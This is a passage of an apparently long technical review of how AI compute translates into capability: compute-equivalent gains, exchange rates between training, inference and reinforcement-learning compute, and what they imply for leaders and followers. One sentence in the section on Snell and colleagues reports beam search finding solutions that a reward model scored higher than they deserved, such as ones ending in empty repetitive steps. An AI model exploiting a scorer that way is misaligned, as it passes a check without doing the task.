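Newer models in a family usually have better pretraining methods as well as more compute. This makes the curve steeper than compute alone would, so the gain looks too small. Suppose each model in a family has ten times the compute of the one before, and better methods are worth another factor of 3. Each step on the curve is then equivalent to 30 times the compute with unchanged methods, so a gain measured as a factor of 10 is really a factor of 30.

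*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the effect of compute only from models that share a training recipe. One of its estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier is about 9× per year, with a range of 3× to 40×, so a curve fitted to models from several years could badly misestimate the effect of compute.

Poorly trained baselines inflate the estimated gain. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had been trained on too little data for its size. This weakened the largest model, so a smaller model with the prompt could easily match it, and the estimated gain was about 9 or more on several benchmarks. When they repeated the estimate with Anthropic models on eight other datasets, seven of the gains were between 1.2 and 2. They dismissed the eighth, 0.05, as meaningless because the larger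 model had scored worse than the smaller one without the prompt. The new datasets were also less mathematical, so poor training of the PaLM models may not explain the whole difference.

The curve of scores against pretraining compute for base models, which have had no post-training, is no use where it is nearly flat, because even a modest improvement from RL then implies an enormous compute-equivalent gain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models' scores with the best scores that post-trained models reached at each level of pretraining compute. The size of the gap depended on the task, and the best post-trained scores rose with compute much more consistently than the base models' scores.

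Some of these gains correspond to training runs nobody could carry out. For Google's Minerva, in the last row of the table above, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to scores on a maths benchmark and got a gain of 1,700 from fine-tuning. Adding a vote among many attempts raised the gain to 1.2 million. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high. Ho and Berg also note that there isn't enough text for pretraining runs many orders of magnitude larger than today's. And if a task requires running code or browsing the web, a plain language model can't do it at any size, so the gain is meaningless.

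The choice of benchmarks probably pushes the estimates up. Researchers tend to report tests on which their technique does well, and benchmark questions usually have clear answers that software can check. A gain of 10 on such a test doesn't mean the model is as useful overall as one with ten times the pretraining compute. Researchers also need to state the token budget with the gain, because versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger thinking budgets tended to show larger gains.

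### What a gain does to a compute ratio

If a technique has a gain of G, a developer that uses it can do as well as one without it that has G times the pretraining compute. For a leader L and a follower F, the ratio that matters is therefore

(G_L × C_L) / (G_F × C_F)

Suppose the leader has nine times the follower's pretraining compute, and reasoning training has a gain of 10 on maths and none on fiction.

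| Who has reasoning training | Effective ratio on maths | Effective ratio on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 9 | 9 |
| Only the leader | 90 | 9 |
| Only the follower | 0.9 | 9 |

A technique that both sides have cancels out of the ratio, but it still changes what each can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets a developer reach a given level of performance with less compute, from a performance effect, which lets a developer reach a higher level with the same compute. A follower can therefore catch up with the leader's present models while the leader moves on to better ones. The leader's advantage shrinks only if performance approaches a ceiling, where further improvement is small or has little use.

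Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI gives a personal best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present level in just under a year. With Ho's 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year, catching up would take between about seven months and more than three years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the different capability levels are averaged.

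A private gain multiplies the leader's advantage until the follower reproduces it. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Reasoning training spread quickly, and DeepSeek came close to matching o1 within months.

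A follower can also have better methods. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours and Meta used 30.8 million on better chips, which suggests a compute-equivalent gain of about 11 for DeepSeek. The comparison uses chip-hours instead of FLOP and includes the effects of every difference between the two models, so it is weak evidence about any single technique.

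Techniques that two models share cancel exactly in a compute ratio only if they help both models equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. They trained small models to compare the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's review, the transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the other changes they tested gave similar gains at every scale. Gains also overlap, and the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding a technique to a model that already has several others may therefore change a compute ratio by less than the technique's published gain.

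RL may be one of the techniques that help the leader more. Shen and colleagues checked their chess results on a language model with a billion parameters, which they pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The versions with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster as RL compute grew. If reasoning training has a compute-equivalent gain of 20 for the leader and 10 for the follower, a ninefold compute ratio between them becomes 18-fold, even though both know the method.

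The part of the gain that comes from longer thinking cancels only if both sides have enough compute to generate the tokens. Under Ho and Berg's even split, a follower that knows how to train a reasoning model but has too few chips to run long traces keeps one factor of about 3 and loses the other, which raises the effective ratio from 9 to about 28. The higher ratio already includes the leader's advantage in inference, so multiplying it by a separate gain for longer thinking would count the same tokens twice.

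## Experiments that trade training compute for inference compute

A follower that lacks the chips for long reasoning traces might make up for it by training a better model, and one that lacks the compute for a large training run might generate longer traces with a weaker model. To measure how far each kind of compute can replace the other, researchers vary the inference compute used by models with different training budgets and look for combinations that reach the same score.

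### Hex

The cleanest of these experiments is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them.

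During training, every search used 64 nodes, or positions. Jones then had saved copies of the networks play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes and rated their strength. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. This trade ended once the search was down to a single node.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought of inference as needing much less compute than training and hadn't expected compute for one to replace compute for the other so easily. Jones suggests this is likely because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Hex is an easy case for search, though, because the program can simulate any continuation exactly and the winner is always clear. The largest training runs also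 used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred million times less than a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

### A rule of thumb from five techniques

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked at five techniques: tree search, step-by-step reasoning, repeated sampling, pruning (removing parameters from a trained model) and overtraining (training a smaller model on more text). With overtraining, a developer could match Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model with a tenth of the inference compute, but only by using 100 times the training compute. With repeated sampling, a developer could match AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs, with a tenth of the training compute and about 30 times the inference compute. One order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaced 0.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute with overtraining and about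 1.5 with repeated sampling.

Their rule of thumb was that each technique reduces either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude and increases the other by somewhat more than one. The rate of 1 to 1.5 that gives training 50 to 60 per cent of a budget comes from this rule. They expected combinations of techniques to save two to three orders of magnitude at most, because the techniques overlap. For instance, overtraining and pruning both work by making the model smaller.

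They made an exception for tasks where software can check an answer with little compute and wrong answers do no harm, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. For these tasks, they thought six orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace three of training compute. This rate of 2 is slightly worse than usual, but the trade can go much further before it stops working.

### What a reliable verifier is worth

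The reason is easiest to see with repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a small model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, and a model trained with ten times as much compute solves it 10 per cent of the time. If a verifier can pick out the right answer, the small model reaches 10 per cent with 10 or 11 attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If the larger model uses three times as much compute per token, the small one needs about 3.5 times as much inference compute to match it. In this example, one order of magnitude of training compute is worth only about half an order of magnitude of inference compute.

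Without a verifier, the developer has to submit one of the attempts at random, so the small model's score stays at 1 per cent however many attempts it makes. No amount of inference can therefore replace the extra training.

Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, needs no verifier but works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 20 per cent, more attempts make the vote more likely to be right, but if those figures are reversed, more attempts make it more likely to be wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. The gains from majority voting and from reward models, which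 are trained to score answers, levelled off after several hundred attempts.

With a verifier and independent retries, the expected compute needed to get a right answer is the compute per attempt divided by the model's success rate. A small model that uses a third as much compute per attempt therefore needs less compute overall whenever its success rate is more than a third of the larger model's.

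Most benchmarks contain some questions that a model can almost never solve, which limits the gain from retrying. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a model's average success rate into the pass@k formula therefore overstates pass@k. Suppose a model solves half the questions 20 per cent of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, for which the formula gives 65 per cent after ten attempts. The true figure is 45 per cent, and more attempts can never raise it above 50. AlphaCode's gains, which METR also cites, slowed similarly. Its score rose from near zero to over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts, but it needed a million attempts to pass 30 per cent.

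McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the value of a verifier on recent models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six Anthropic and OpenAI models submit repeated answers to each task, with software that either reported whether each answer was right or only confirmed that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, retrying added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The 9.3 figure overstates the gain for a user without a verifier, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, and such a user wouldn't know which one to take. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, retrying added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback probably mattered less there because a model can run its own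 code to see whether it works.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

When no exact verifier exists, a developer can train a model to estimate which attempts are right. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition maths problems. Their reward model scored each step of a solution, so it could guide a beam search, in which the model writes several possible first steps, the program keeps those with the highest scores, and the model continues from them. Beam search beat scoring complete solutions when inference compute was limited, but often did worse when there was more of it. With enough search, the program found solutions that scored higher than they deserved, such as ones that ended in repetitive, empty steps.

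They also trained the model to revise its own answers, an early form of longer reasoning. A series of revisions worked slightly better than the same number of separate attempts. But about 38 per cent of right answers became wrong at the next revision, so the program still had to choose among the revisions at the end. Revision alone suited easy questions, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and separate attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

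Snell and colleagues then compared this small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. Training the larger model on the same text takes 14 times as much compute, and so does each token it writes. The small model can use what it saves on both for extra inference. If R is the number of tokens users will want divided by the number of pretraining tokens, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

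14 + (3 × 13) / R

and still use no more compute in total than the larger model. The 3 is there because a pretraining token takes three times as much compute as a generated one. The table applies the formula to the three values of R that they tested. Its last column gives the exchange rate if the two models score the same.

| R | Small model's inference compute, compared with answering once | Compared with the larger model | Orders of magnitude of inference worth one of training |
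|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times | Under 0.1 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the small model solved them. On the easiest questions, the small model did better even when R was 22, so the exchange rate was under 0.1 and very little extra inference compute was needed to replace the training. On questions of medium difficulty, it generally did better only when R was low. On the hardest, no method made much progress, so inference could not replace training at any rate. Exchange rates within a single benchmark can therefore range from almost zero to infinity, and the average depends on the benchmark's mix of questions.

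The set-up favoured the small model. The larger model answered each question only once, with no search or revision. It was also trained on no more text than the small one, which is probably not the best way to use 14 times the compute. The comparison also left out the compute for the 2,048 attempts per question used to sort the questions by difficulty.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on the same kind of maths problems. The best method of using inference compute depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and also found that no method was best everywhere. According to a mathematical analysis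 in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra attempts help more than extra training, provided that the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models can try an approach, check it and start again within one long trace. The closest thing to a measured exchange rate for them is Ruiloba Portilla's comparison on GPQA Diamond, where ten times as much training compute cut the number of tokens needed to score 70 per cent by a factor of 14. He grouped published test runs by training compute and number of tokens, averaged the ten best scores in each group, and found where each average reached that score. On a test of reasoning over long documents, ten times as much training compute also cut the tokens needed by a factor of about ten.

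The GPQA rate of 1.2 is measured in tokens, and it is lower in FLOP. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models took 9 times as much training compute as the smaller one but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. If the same was true of the models in the GPQA comparison, the rate in FLOP is about 1.0.

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on the same day, so they make a cleaner comparison than models from different developers and years. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks. Each of these rates is calculated from only two reasoning settings.

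Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off or fell at the highest token counts. But he compared different models, so this may only mean that the models that wrote the most weren't the best ones. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same models larger budgets. The table shows the average gains from raising the budget above the usual limit in published tests, and the slopes implied by those gains.

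| Test | Token budget | Gain in points | Points per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |

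The gain on TerminalBench was small only because its budget rose so little. On HealthBench, where the model has no way to check its advice, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems.

The extra tokens also helped some models more than others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. A follower with the weaker model could therefore overtake a leader on the small budget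 by using 20 times as many tokens. If both use the large budget, the leader's advantage grows slightly, from 3 times the follower's horizon to 3.5 times.

### Training a model that will make many attempts

All these experiments start from models that developers had already trained. Roberts and colleagues asked how a developer should train a model if it knows that the model will make many attempts at each task. They fitted one formula to 106 small models with 5 to 901 million parameters:

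L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −log pass@k, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Increasing N improves each attempt, but training and inference both take more compute, so a fixed inference budget allows fewer attempts.

The best models were much smaller than usual and trained on much more text. The standard rule, from the 2022 paper that introduced Chinchilla, is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but it does not account for inference compute. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, that rule gives a model with roughly 455 million parameters. Roberts and colleagues compared such a model with one that had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. Within the same inference budget, the small model could make 27 attempts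 and the larger one 2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model scored 49.9 per cent and the larger one 27.3 per cent.

These two models used equal amounts of training compute, so the exchange rate also depends on how a developer uses that compute. However, the small model's advantage requires a perfect verifier. Without one, a user who gets 27 guesses at a missing word can't tell which is right. Roberts and colleagues also tested only simple tasks and no models trained with RL, and fine-tuning reduced the advantage on some tests.

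Their formula adds the effects of training and of repeated attempts, so training can't change how much an extra attempt helps. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model without that assumption. In this model, more training makes success rise faster with each further attempt, so the best way to split a budget gives more to training than a fixed exchange rate would suggest. AISI's results with newer models suggest the same.

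### Why the rate drifts

An exchange rate measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next, because the inference needed for a given score keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year. Epoch AI attributes the general trend to shorter reasoning, better software, cheaper hardware and distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of larger ones. It also warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the trend may look faster than it is.

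Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Part of this fall came from competition and cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations a task needs. To remove those effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. Ruiloba Portilla's factor of 73 a year also measures falling prices, and it is sensitive to a few expensive early models. His weighted average is 27 when he leaves out the capability level where o1 distorts the trend.

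The exchange rate would stay the same if the inference compute needed for every score fell by the same factor on every model. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

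Findings differ on whether a tenfold increase in inference compute now brings a larger gain than it used to. AISI finds that it does on long tasks where a model can check its work, while Ruiloba Portilla finds no consistent trend on tests made up mostly of short questions. Both could be right, in which case the exchange rate has moved in favour of inference mainly for long tasks.

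## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning compute

The inference experiments start from finished models, so they can't show what a developer gains from more RL compute. Three other studies vary RL compute directly and suggest that its value depends heavily on the pretraining before it.

### One model, trained for a long time

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) introduced the S-curve for RL that Shen and colleagues later used. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve's ceiling A, midpoint C_mid and steepness γ to the results.

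If p is the fraction of the total gain achieved so far, the S-curve can be rearranged as

p / (1 − p) = (C / C_mid)^γ

Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the gain multiplies the left side by 81, so it multiplies compute by 81^(1/γ). In the standard run γ was 1.92, which makes this a factor of about 10. Another tenfold increase could then add less than a tenth of the gain. The factor is rough because Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 chip-hours, at the low end of the curve, out of their fits. When they trained one model on maths and programming together, γ for programming was only 1.09, so going from 10 to 90 per cent of the gain multiplied compute by about 56.

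A developer near the ceiling has to raise it to make further progress. The table shows the fitted values for the standard run and three runs that each differed from it in one way.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint, in chip-hours | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
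| Larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts raised the maximum performance that training could reach but slowed progress towards it. According to the fitted curves, the run with longer attempts had made half of its total gain after 11,272 chip-hours, by which point the standard run had made 95 per cent of its own. Longer attempts would therefore be the better choice only for a developer with a large RL budget.

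Some details of training also raised the ceiling. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small differences matter. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into adjustments, also raised it considerably. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the scores, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

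Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. The ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of one another, roughly the difference between repeated runs of the same recipe. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, so the effects of separate improvements can't simply be added up. A poor recipe can also waste compute. Their version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more and more attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

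In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the score up to 100,000. This was a fairly easy test, because the fitted values imply that the model had already made 93 per cent of its eventual gain by 50,000 chip-hours and 98 per cent by the end. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything, while actual scores levelled off near 0.65.

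Llama 4 Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. This suggests a developer with a better pretrained model needs much less RL to reach a given score, but a comparison of two models with different designs can't establish how the saving depends on pretraining.

### The same training on models of many sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the effect of size more systematically. They ran the same RL on seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems. Altogether they trained 63 models. Their measure L is the share of 500 new problems that a model gets wrong, which they fitted with

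log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

C is RL compute and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the height of each model's line, and the slope k(N) measures how fast errors fall as RL compute grows. The slope rises with model size towards a limit K, reaching half of K at size N₀.

For the models without earlier instruction training, the fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. These values imply the following effects of a tenfold increase in RL compute.

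| Parameters | Slope k | Fall in the share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
| No limit on size | 0.152 | 30% |

Tan and colleagues used this fit to predict the slope of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the prediction was close to the measured slope. At low compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model still did better than the larger one, because each of its training steps used less compute and it could take more of them.

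The slope K depends on more than model size. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models well, but K was between 0.074 and 0.089, compared with 0.128 to 0.144 for the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5. The RL method and problems were the same, so the difference presumably comes from how Meta and Alibaba trained the models beforehand.

The formula implies that enough compute would reduce errors to zero. Khatri and colleagues' longer runs suggest that this is wrong, and Tan and colleagues' appendix offers an alternative formula, an S-curve with a minimum error. Tan and colleagues' slopes are best read as describing the steep middle of that curve. They also counted only the 6 FLOP per parameter per token used for learning and left out generation, which shifts each line sideways without changing its slope.

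Scores improved on other maths tests but barely changed on programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. No amount of this RL could replace pretraining for programming, science or logic.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

Shen and colleagues chose chess because it let them repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. Then they fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right. The RL experiments used four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

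They summarized the results in one law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, or pass@1, after RL compute C. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP, so f(L) is the score the model reaches with that amount. The second term adds or subtracts points when the model gets more or less RL than that, and g(N, T) is the number of points per order of magnitude. It depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T:

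f(L) = a + b e^(−cL)

g(N, T) = d + h log₁₀ T + j log₁₀ N

The remaining letters are fitted constants. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and more RL did not erase this advantage. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰.

Refitting the law without each model size in turn gave values of the constant h between 0.016 and 0.019. Ten times as many pretraining tokens therefore raised the slope of the RL curve by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Ten times as many parameters raised it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

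This law approximates the middle of the S-curve with a straight line, since most runs were too short to reach a plateau. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained far enough for a ceiling to be estimated. It ranged from 12 to 47 per cent and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss, so better pretraining raised the ceiling as well as the slope.

When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to about 5 points when they predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs from runs with smaller models. Extrapolating to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger, could produce much bigger errors.

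They then asked how to divide a fixed budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best measured share for RL rose from 5 per cent at small budgets to 32 per cent at large ones. They also used the law to predict scores for combinations they hadn't trained. In these predictions, the best model size grew with the budget, and RL's best share rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. Scores changed little near the best split, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the range of nearly optimal shares also rose.

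The law explains the rise by two effects of extra pretraining. Pretraining loss can't fall below a certain floor, so extra pretraining brings smaller and smaller improvements. The extra tokens also make the RL curve steeper. The simple sum of logarithms, which gives each stage a constant share, leaves out both effects.

The RL slope also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens across 14 versions of their billion-parameter language model, which were pretrained on different amounts of mathematical text. Every version had the same number of parameters, so these experiments can't confirm the effect of model size. They did not work out the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL for text.

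Those shares could be quite different outside chess. In chess, ten times as much pretraining data cuts the reducible part of the loss by a factor of nearly 5, compared with about 2 for ordinary language. Chess also has exact rules, a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and puzzles with a single accepted solution. A model that writes reports or runs a long software project needs broad knowledge, and automated checks often can't score its work reliably.

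### New abilities or greater reliability

All these results depend on pass@1, which RL can raise by teaching a model to solve problems it could never solve before or by making it more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, helps to separate these two effects.

Suppose a pretrained model can solve 80 per cent of problems, each on 5 per cent of attempts, and can't solve the others. After RL it can solve only 60 per cent of problems, but each on half of its attempts. Its pass@1 has risen from 4 to 30 per cent, but with 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves almost 80 per cent and the RL version only 60.

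Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256).

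They concluded that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new ways to reason. As further evidence, they showed that the original model assigned high probability to the solutions its RL version wrote, though they tested this on only two competition problems.

One objection is that a model can guess the right answer to a maths problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, many of the original model's successes no longer count, while the RL version still scores well. Another language model judges the reasoning, and it could make mistakes.

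Guessing can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. The original model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL version for 23 of 25. The original models also overtook the RL versions on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the outcome. Khatri and colleagues cite the ProRL experiment, in which 16,000 chip-hours of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model reportedly produced solutions beyond its original abilities.

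Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial maths problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They also checked every step of the models' solutions, so lucky guesses didn't count. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20.

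RL extended what a model could do only when the practice problems were difficult but still solvable, since a model that always fails gets no useful reward. Pretraining also had to include some of the relevant material. When Zhang and colleagues put familiar calculations into a new kind of story, RL failed to transfer the skill if that kind of story made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1 per cent.

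On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that were already among the chess model's top three. On harder ones, it more often promoted correct moves that had started with less than a 5 per cent probability, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Shen and colleagues tested whether RL had exaggerated the model's existing preferences by the same amount everywhere. This explained only 17 per cent of the change in one model they examined.

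Because RL strengthened wrong moves as well as right ones, pass@16 barely improved in the larger chess models and sometimes fell. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. A developer that can easily check many attempts should therefore value RL less than one that has to rely on the first answer. RL still saves inference compute. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 5 to 50 per cent, the expected number of attempts needed for a success falls from 20 to 2.

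### How the exchange rate changes

The chess results give approximate exchange rates. When a budget is divided optimally, each stage's share is proportional to its slope. If fine-tuning is small enough to ignore, an RL share of 20 per cent implies that one order of magnitude of pretraining compute is worth about four of RL compute, and a share of 28 per cent implies that it is worth about 2.6.

Ord's estimate of 3 for commercial models falls between these two figures. That may be a coincidence, given how different chess is from language. For the 20-million-parameter model, the measured shares imply a much wider range, from 19 at the smallest budgets to about 2 at the largest.

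These rates apply only when compute is divided optimally between pretraining and RL. A model that has nearly reached its RL ceiling gains almost nothing from more RL, so increasing RL compute by any amount could help less than increasing pretraining compute tenfold. The rates also depend on the metric, since RL looks far less valuable when measured by pass@16 than by pass@1.

More compute in either stage also increases the gain from the other, because the chess law multiplies the logarithm of pretraining tokens by the logarithm of RL compute. Suppose a follower gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a leader has a model of the same size with ten times as much pretraining data. With h at 0.017, the leader gains 6.7 points from each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute then adds 13.4 points for the leader and 10 for the follower. To match the leader's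 gain, the follower would need to increase its RL compute about 480-fold, and it would still trail by the leader's initial advantage from the extra pretraining.

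## Exchange rates read from published charts of deployed models

The models in those experiments were small, and developers of the largest models usually don't publish their training curves. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* used the few charts OpenAI had released to estimate the exchange rate between RL and inference compute at commercial scale.

### OpenAI's o1 chart

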